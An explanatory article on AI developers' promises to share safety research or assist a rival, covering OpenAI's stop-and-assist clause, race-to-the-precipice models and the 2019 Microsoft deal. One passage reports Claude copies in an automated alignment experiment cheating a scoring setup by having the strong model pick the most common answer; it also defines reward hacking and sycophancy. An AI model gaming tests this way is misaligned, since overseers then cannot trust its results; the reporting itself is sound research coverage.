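# Promises by AI Developers to Share Safety Breakthroughs or Assist a Rival

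## What these promises are and why a company would make them

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI promised that if a careful and well-intentioned rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Some writers call this promise "merge and assist", but OpenAI didn't mention a merger, so "stop-and-assist clause" is more accurate. OpenAI has since issued newer principles, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that they don't mention stepping aside for a rival. AI developers have also made milder promises of this kind, mostly to share what they learn about making AI safe.

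In the clause, OpenAI promised to help a competitor win, which is an odd thing for a company to do. Companies do leave markets and license inventions to each other, but usually for payment or because they have already lost. OpenAI's promise was to take effect late in the race to build AGI, while it could still win and its investors and staff would have the most to lose from helping a rival.

OpenAI's stated reason was a fear that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. Suppose two companies are each a year away from a system that could do enormous damage if it went wrong. Each could spend six more months on testing, but neither will, since the other might use those months to finish first. If one withdraws, the other has time for the tests. The company that withdrew gives up its chance to finish first, but it also lowers its own risk of being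 harmed by a botched system, since the damage would spread beyond the developer. This reasoning would persuade only a company that cares how the race ends as well as who wins it. OpenAI described itself as such a company when it wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, has a more practical reason for sharing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a "Race to the Top" in which a company publishes its safety techniques, other companies adopt them, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match them. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that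 practice. The evidence is one executive's experience of hiring. The mechanism also suits visible practices that are easy to adopt better than large sacrifices, because a company that has left the race gains little from attracting recruits. Amodei also concedes that a company influences others more when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

A less flattering motive is possible too. A promise about a distant event earns trust today and costs nothing until the event arrives.

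There is also a case against stopping, even for a well-meaning company. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. A company that carries out a stop-and-assist promise withdraws as a competitor at the very end of the race and adds its strength to a rival. Anyone who defends the promise has to argue that a rushed finish to the race is more dangerous than a single winner, or explain what would restrain the winner.

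### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers any system that performs well enough, regardless of how it works internally. Two honest observers could disagree about how to count "most" work, and so about whether a system qualifies if it writes software better than any engineer but cannot repair a boiler. They could therefore date the arrival of AGI years apart. The same ambiguity affects any promise that depends on how near AGI is.

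A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to identify the very large developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers even a six-week delay very substantial. With gaps this small, a company that stepped aside for a rival might well be giving up a race it could still have won.

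Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. It addresses misalignment, which Fortune (2026) explained as the risk that a system's goals or behavior diverge from its developers' intentions, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy or ability. Much of the daily work is concrete. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that researchers can already measure. One is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Another is reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success and leaves the real task undone. A researcher picks such a failure, finds or builds a test for it, changes the model's training until the failure becomes rarer, and checks that the model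 has not become worse at other things.

In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run and interpret most of the experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave nine copies of a Claude model a workspace each, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. The copies worked on how to train a strong model with only a much weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stood in for people, who must one day supervise systems smarter than they are. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, while the copies devised methods, ran the experiments, read the results and decided what to try next. They outscored two human researchers who had spent a week on the same problem. Some copies also cheated. On a set of math tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose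 that answer every time. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, and concluded that people must still inspect both the results and the methods.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Conversely, agents that can run alignment experiments can also run many of the experiments that make models more capable. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the design and training of their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. A company that automates alignment research is therefore also building the means to pull ahead of its rivals.

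A company with such a lead might use it for a pivotal act, a single drastic action by which the first holder of powerful AI stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The stock example, from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train their models. The reasoning is that even if a company makes its own system perfectly safe, a careless developer's system could still endanger everyone. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* reproduces the term's original definition, which covers only actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", so a useful new safety technique would not normally qualify.

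Even someone who thinks a pivotal act would work may ask what right a company has to carry one out. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. A kidnapper can lock a person in a room just as a judge can, but only the judge has the right to. A company that destroyed its rivals' chips would have overruled every government on earth without a mandate from anyone. The same complaint applies, less dramatically, to a company that lets AI systems build their own successors, if outsiders bear part of the risk. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that AGI must be "democratically governed". Euronews reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, has likened the pull of AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that his remedy is to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. Sharing lets people use and check a company's results, but it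 does not give them a vote on whether the company should have run the research.

### What a company can give up

Promises of this family differ most in what the company hands over. Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, will serve to show how.

Under a stop-and-assist promise, Alder stops competing with Birch and helps it instead. Suppose Birch is about eighteen months from AGI, has a good safety record and is testing its systems carefully, while Alder is four months behind. Alder cancels its next large training run, lends Birch its computers and sends over its best engineers. Any AGI that results will belong to Birch. Alder may negotiate for a share of the profits or a board seat, but it has given up building its own AGI, which it was founded to do. It also could not easily restart, because its staff and computers would be working on Birch's system.

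Under a safety-sharing promise, Alder keeps competing and has to share only safety findings or techniques, whether with rivals, governments or the public. For instance, Alder's researchers might discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes from the people who check them. Alder would tell Birch at once, and include the test that exposes the problem and the change in training that fixes it. Alder would lose some competitive advantage, because Birch would get for free the research Alder paid for and could use it to make a more dependable product. But Alder would also benefit from making an accident at Birch less likely if the public would blame the whole industry for one.

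These promises are hard to apply to dual-use findings, meaning safety results that could also raise capabilities or help someone do harm. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail helps Birch repair its own, but also helps an attacker break them. OpenAI expected this tension in the Charter, writing that safety and security concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing while sharing safety research would become more important. Someone has to decide which results are too dangerous to share, and a company that decides for itself can withhold commercially valuable results by classifying them as dangerous.

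Alder might instead promise to publish the alignment research that its AI systems produce. Suppose Alder has five thousand agents work on alignment for a month, and they find a better way to train honest models. Alder would then publicly post the method, code, data and failed attempts. This promise deserves separate treatment from smaller cases of knowledge sharing because Alder's lead could grow so fast if it kept the results to itself. Anthropic has suggested that thousands of such agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. A rival with weaker agents could not catch up by hiring researchers, as it could when people did the research. People outside Alder and Birch could also read the published work. They would include university researchers, who could check it for errors, which matters when the agents are known to cheat, and people with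 bad intentions.

### Four questions to ask of any promise

Four questions apply to any promise by an AI developer: what triggers it, who decides that it has been triggered, what the company must then do, and what happens if the company does not do it. People can rely on a fire insurance policy because the answers to these questions are clear. A fire triggers the insurer's duty to pay. An assessor, and in a dispute a court, decides whether there was a fire of the kind the policy covers. The insurer must then pay a stated sum, and the customer can sue if it does not.

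OpenAI only partly specified when its stop-and-assist clause would apply. It said a "typical" trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years, and it left the details of its help to case-by-case agreements. It did not say who would decide whether the clause applied or set a penalty for breaking the promise.

Those gaps matter because it is hard for outsiders to tell when the promise has been triggered. Birch keeps its progress secret, and even its own staff may disagree about how close they are. If Alder is the judge, it has a strong incentive to find that Birch is not close yet, or not careful enough to deserve help. Birch, in turn, might exaggerate its progress to get rid of a competitor. An outside judge would need access to both companies' secrets. Alder could also do very little and still claim to have kept its promise, since "assisting" a rival might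 mean anything from handing over a building full of chips to answering its emails.

A promise to share safety findings usually has no trigger in this sense, because it applies every day. The company instead decides smaller matters that are harder to observe, namely which findings count as safety findings, how soon it must share them, and which are too dangerous to release. Outsiders can notice that a company failed to stop a training run, but they will seldom learn that it chose not to write a paper.

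The question about consequences bears most directly on whether a promise is credible, meaning that others have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so is against its interests. A borrower who pledges a house makes a more credible promise than an equally sincere one who gives only their word. Developers could similarly make their promises more credible by signing a contract with a penalty, submitting to an outside auditor or supporting a law that binds their rivals too. Without such arrangements, only its reputation and the conscience of its staff hold a company to its word, and both are under the most strain when the company is close to winning what it is competing for.

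### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Until recently, people did this research, so a promise to publish what AI systems discover would have covered very little. OpenAI reported on September 6, 2026 that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) called this three days of research output. That overstates it, because the figure measures the time agents spent working, and OpenAI added that people still set the priorities and judge the results. Even so, the research is clearly shifting toward AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, put building one and working with it on the alignment problem first among the company's goals.

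OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. By mid-September, both Altman and Amodei had said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Neither of their companies can slow the field alone, and each would fall behind if it tried.

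## 2013–2017: Why a race makes developers cut safety, and what sharing changes

OpenAI feared that developers would have no time for precautions in the final stretch of AGI development. Five years before OpenAI's Charter, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described the same risk with a small mathematical model. Readers can use the model to calculate how much safety a leading developer gives up when a rival is close behind, and what a promise of help from that rival would have to change.

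### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

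In another example with the invented developers Birch and Alder, Birch has a capability of 0.9 and Alder 0.7. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, Birch wins by 0.4 to 0.2. Alder can overtake Birch by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3, but its AI would then have a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Whether Alder would do this depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a team's own success at 1 and of a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Companies' enmity may well be below 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms and gives two possible reasons. Being first may bring only a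 modest advantage, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firms care about.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

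### What the teams know, and how many there are

The answer also depends on whether each team knows no one's capability (not even its own), only its own, or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

The calculation is simplest when the teams have no information. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and the teams choose that level, or total safety if the formula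 gives more than 1. The formula gives a lower value when there are more teams or more enmity.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut the most. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
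|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

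Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut safety that an ignorant team lacks. The ranking of the other two conditions can change. When µ and enmity are both low, a race in which teams know every team's capability can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

Later work limits where this finding applies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart in the race and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge, except in very decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees a win. The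 race in the 2013 model is fully decisive, because the highest score always wins.

Teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This result seems more realistic for companies that watch each other over years.

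### Two developers who know each other's capabilities

The most relevant case for a promise to assist is a race between two developers who both know the exact gap between them, D. Birch is at 0.9 and Alder is at 0.7, so D = 0.2, and Birch must decide how much safety it can maintain without losing its lead.

Suppose Birch chooses a safety level of s. If Alder lets Birch win, Birch's AI succeeds with probability s, and Alder values that success at 1 − e. Alder's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake instead, Alder has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its own AI then succeeds with a probability of about s − D, and Alder values that success at 1. Overtaking pays if

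s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

Birch can therefore keep its lead only if its safety is at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than that. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With D = 0.2 it works out as follows:

| Alder's enmity | Birch's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if Birch's safety is 0.4, letting Birch win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to Alder. Overtaking is also worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so Alder has no reason to try.

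The limit on Birch's safety depends on its lead and on how badly Alder wants to stop it, however careful Birch would like to be. Birch's own enmity doesn't appear in the formula.

### What a promise to assist changes

A promise to assist can lower Alder's enmity. If Alder would share in the benefits of Birch's success, or cares more about a safe outcome than about who achieves it, then Alder has less to lose if Birch wins. If Alder's enmity falls from 1 to 0.2, Birch can go from almost no precautions to total safety without losing its lead.

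But Birch has to choose its safety level based on what it believes about Alder. If it thinks the promise is empty, it will stay at 0.2 even if Alder is sincere. This caution is reasonable, because Birch could lose the race by trusting Alder. Suppose Birch trusts Alder and chooses total safety, while Alder's enmity is still 1. If Birch has no time to respond, Alder can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would then be about 20%, down from 80% without any trust.

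Promises are easier to believe when they come with something that makes losing less damaging. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the developer that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcement. Under OpenAI's clause, the follower would instead have helped the leader, and was promised nothing definite in return.

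When there is a third developer, Alder's assistance matters as well as its stopping. Suppose Cedar is 0.3 behind Birch, has an enmity of 1 and has promised nothing. Once Alder steps aside, Birch still has to worry about Cedar, so it can raise its safety only from 0.2 to 0.3. If Alder's engineers and computers add 0.2 to Birch's capability, Birch's lead over Cedar grows to 0.5, and its safety also rises to 0.5.

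Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative scenario to estimate how little one lab achieves by holding back alone. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When all three race, each spends half of its computing power on capability research, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab almost stops that research, the others only cut their share to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same restraint, it falls to 6%. Because the 75% is assumed, the levels mean little by themselves, but the difference between one lab's restraint and everyone's is very large. The restrained lab in this scenario only slows down and does not help its rivals.

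### Bostrom on what developers should share

Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and lower enmity. But sharing can also shrink the leader's lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined which kinds of openness would help and which would make the race worse.

OpenAI was new at the time, and openness was part of its public identity. Its co-founder Elon Musk had argued that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But if every developer can use the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front when the race ends. In the 2013 model, this means a smaller D. If Birch's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 while Alder's enmity stays at 0.5,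 the level of safety Birch can maintain drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

Bostrom described two precautions that a leading developer cannot take if it has no margin over its rivals. One is to pause for safety work that can be finished only after the rest of the system is built. The other is to accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe version. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

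Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques differently, calling it "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition matters most for dual-use findings. Part of his argument is that people can fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also be more inclined to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it, while a developer's own staff have more to gain from making the system powerful. He added that outsiders might dilute the focus of an exceptional, safety-minded group, but that most groups will think they are exceptional.

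Telling people what a system can do, without telling them how to build it, helps governments and the public prepare, but in some models, including the one from 2013, it also makes the race more intense. Bostrom welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to work against it. He suggested that developers own shares in each other, start joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a trusted neutral party to monitor progress and settle disputes. This is close to the idea behind the stop-and-assist clause, and it includes the outside judge that OpenAI's clause lacked.

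Bostrom also considered a developer that starts open and becomes secretive later. Such a developer loses little by sharing early, because its early findings would have spread before the final stage anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Any promise that a company can withdraw on its own has the same weakness.

On capability findings, Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an ideal case. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all advance together and none can get ahead. A lab then cannot win by hurrying, and it bears the full danger that its research adds, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. The two results are compatible because they assume different degrees of sharing. Bostrom was worried about openness that brings rivals closer but still lets one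 of them win. Gan assumes sharing so complete that no lab can win by speed, but acknowledges that this possibility returns if labs publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. Sharing between real companies is likely to be partial, so Bostrom's warning is the better guide.

### When shared safety knowledge leads to more risk

Bostrom's favorable verdict on sharing safety techniques has since run into a difficulty, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents as a puzzle. In this hypothetical case, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before.

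The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, though the belts still save lives overall. AI developers are more strongly tempted to take extra risks, because they can use the added safety to build something more powerful and beat their rivals. In an extreme case, competition cancels the entire safety benefit.

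In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about states racing for military technology, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a safety improvement can even increase the danger. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state has a reason to wait because it can deploy without any risk once it reaches the top level of knowledge. As in the 2013 model, enmity measures how bad it is to lose, and a disaster is always worse than a loss.

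In one of their examples, one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the other state waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level.
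- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose a scientist shares a finding that lowers this risk from 21% to 16%. Each deployment of the most powerful version becomes safer, but the states switch from never using it at this stage to always using it, so the overall chance of disaster rises. If further findings lower the risk below 16%, the overall chance of disaster falls again, because the states are already using the most powerful version and have no bolder option to switch to.

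In this model, sharing safety knowledge therefore backfires when fear of a disaster restrains developers and the improvement is just large enough to remove that fear. For example, an AI company that is delaying a release because its safeguards are inadequate might release sooner if a finding improves them slightly. Sharing helps when developers are already reckless, or when the improvement is large enough to outweigh their bolder behavior. Stafford and colleagues concluded that researchers should sometimes wait to share small advances until they can share enough of them to reduce risk substantially.

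More enmity between developers never makes the race safer, but it makes safety findings more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already taking the risks. A promise to assist a rival that lowered enmity would make the race safer, but it would also make small shared safety findings more likely to backfire.

The result that danger can increase outright when states are level requires a weaker version that works moderately well and is quite safe, so that the states have a good alternative to the most powerful one. The states also have only a few versions to choose from, which makes their behavior jump from cautious to reckless at a particular level of risk. Where there were several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues studied only the least dangerous, so real states might be reckless from the start. Modeling Cooperation, whose app uses a related model by Trager and colleagues, considers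 an outright increase "highly unlikely" in practice. In that model it occurs only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. A partial loss of the benefit is much easier to produce, but it too disappears once companies are so close to the limits of performance that going further would cost too much.

In Gan's calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the three labs didn't react. But they react by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remained, which supports sharing safety findings even among competitors.

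Stafford and colleagues also found a case in which helping a rival catch up makes everyone safer. A state that is behind may gamble on a poorly understood technology because it sees no other way to win. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. This happens when enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance of success. When either is low, the state that is behind tends to wait, and catching up makes the race more dangerous, as Bostrom feared. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices.

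Fudenberg and Koh give a more hopeful account of safety progress. In their model, there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable AI is ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily and protects both firms, as published safety research would. The leading firm can pause until the threshold catches up. The faster it rises, the shorter the pause and the less profit the firm gives up, so restraint is easier to sustain. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both may keep racing when the danger is low enough, because each expects the other to race.

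## 2018–2020: OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help, and the Microsoft deal

If each developer races because it expects the others to race, one of them can try to change that expectation with a public promise. OpenAI made such a promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. Fourteen months later, OpenAI was closing a deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block any merger. OpenAI's staff argued over whether the promise still held.

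### How OpenAI came to write the clause

OpenAI said it had refined the strategy in the Charter over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organization. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was then a senior researcher at OpenAI and had a large part in the document. Much of what outsiders know about his role comes from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI show that he argued for the stop-and-assist clause. A *Wall Street Journal* article on the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic, republished by To Vima, adds that Amodei was annoyed when co-founder Greg Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had.

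A few months earlier, in the fall of 2017, Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation suggesting that the nonprofit could coordinate AI companies, and later connect them with the US government, as a step toward international control of advanced AI. According to To Vima's article, the presentation gave Brockman a fundraising idea, which was that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the *New Yorker*'s version, in which OpenAI's policy director at the time described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma that would make it dangerous for any country not to pay. Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI's leaders dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

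Nobody in these accounts traces the clause directly to that presentation, but the accounts show that OpenAI's leaders had recently discussed profiting from a race between nations, and that the threat of resignations helped stop them. OpenAI depended heavily on idealistic staff. Farrow said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that OpenAI couldn't always match Google's pay, so it told recruits they would be working for the good guys. A promise to put a safe outcome ahead of winning suited that pitch well, whether or not anyone expected to act on it.

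### Which rivals would qualify

OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". A "project" could be a company, a university group or a government program. "Value-aligned" is much harder to apply, because OpenAI didn't say whose values it meant. The natural standard is the rest of the Charter, in which OpenAI committed to using AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding undue concentrations of power.

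By that standard, it is unclear whether the clause covered Google, probably the strongest candidate in 2018 to reach AGI first. Kahn (2019) described OpenAI's founding as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology. OpenAI could later decide that Google's size and profit motive counted against its values, which would exclude Google from the clause, or that they didn't, which would commit OpenAI to helping the company its founders had set out to counter.

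"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a team can worry about safety constantly and still build a dangerous system. OpenAI named no test, audit or track record that a rival would need to qualify. Competition could also keep a rival from qualifying. In the 2013 race model, Birch takes few precautions because Alder is close behind. Alder could judge from those precautions that Birch isn't careful enough to deserve help and keep racing, even though its own pursuit is the reason Birch is careless. A fairer test would be how careful Birch would become once Alder stepped aside, but that is much harder to know.

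### When the promise would take effect

The rival also had to be a project that "comes close to building AGI before we do". This can mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI does, or that the rival is on course to finish first. Under the first reading, OpenAI would owe a rival nothing if OpenAI was already close to AGI. That would exempt a neck-and-neck race, where the 2013 model predicts the fewest precautions. The second reading covers such a race, but only if OpenAI admits that it is behind.

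OpenAI explained "close" with an example trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It said only that this "might be" a "typical" condition, so it could choose a different threshold in any actual case. It also didn't say whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. A reckless project could have a 90% chance of building AGI but a 10% chance of doing so safely.

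If OpenAI adopted the threshold as written, it would stop competing when a rival had about an even chance of building AGI within two years. If the rival's chance of success were the same every year, that chance would be about 29% a year, and there would be a 25% chance that the rival still hadn't built AGI after four years. OpenAI didn't say whether it could start competing again in the meantime.

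The threshold works even less well with several rivals. If three careful rivals each had an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%, but none would individually reach 50%, so OpenAI could keep competing with all three. Applying the threshold to their combined chance would avoid this, though OpenAI would then have to choose which rival to help. Every version requires someone to estimate a probability that nobody can measure, and people still dispute whether any rival has met the condition.

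### What OpenAI would have to do

OpenAI wrote that it would "attempt" to build AGI and "strive" to lead in some areas, but it used the firmer word "commit" for its promise to stop competing and start assisting. It is less clear what OpenAI would have to stop doing, since AI developers compete over research, customers, staff and chips. In 2018 competing mostly meant research. As late as July 2019, in a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI said that building a product would mean changing its focus. For a company with many paying customers, the same promise could mean giving up far more. The promise also covers only competition with "this project", so OpenAI could keep competing with everyone else, which might be useful if a third, less careful developer was also in the race.

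The Charter sets no minimum for how much help "assisting" requires. Later accounts have tended to make the duty more definite than it is. Tech Brew describes it as donating OpenAI's resources to the rival, though OpenAI did not promise a donation. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, summarizes the pledge as applying "under specific conditions", but OpenAI did not fix any conditions.

The charter left these matters to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to consent. It might refuse OpenAI's help because it doesn't want a competitor's engineers to see its secrets. OpenAI might ask for something in return, such as outside safety tests or a say in how the rival uses its AGI. Such conditions could make the promise more valuable to the public than unconditional help, because they would restrain the winner. But negotiations take time, and with only two years left, either side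 could stall until the race was over. Anyone else with rights over OpenAI's staff, technology or computers might also have to agree.

### The Charter's other promises

Just before the clause, OpenAI also promised to do safety research and to drive "broad adoption" of that work by other AI developers. This promise has no triggering condition, so it applied from the day OpenAI published it. It also requires more than publishing papers, because to drive adoption OpenAI has to make its methods usable and persuade competitors to spend money on them. But OpenAI set no amount or deadline, so a critic would struggle to prove that it had tried too little.

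In the passage about publishing, OpenAI committed itself to "providing public goods", which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. It predicted that sharing safety research would matter more as its other publishing shrank, but it didn't promise to share more of it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is holding research back for safety or for profit. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Elon Musk wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open". An exclusive license can keep a model from people who would misuse it, and it gives the license holder something to sell.

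Other parts of the Charter were in tension with the clause. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. It expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It was already preparing to raise the money commercially. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft's leaders learned of a plan for a commercial arm in March 2018, a month before OpenAI published the Charter. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. It would bring in investors who would lose money if OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing.

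### The 2019 negotiations

OpenAI's researchers had found that larger language models worked better but were expensive to train. Big Think quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2019 that the mission needed a "much more gigantic" amount of money than he had originally thought. OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the limit was larger than 90% of public companies and didn't seem very constraining. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire, the terms included an option to invest a second billion, exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology.

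According to the *New Yorker* passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during these negotiations, with preserving the stop-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that gave Microsoft the power to block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

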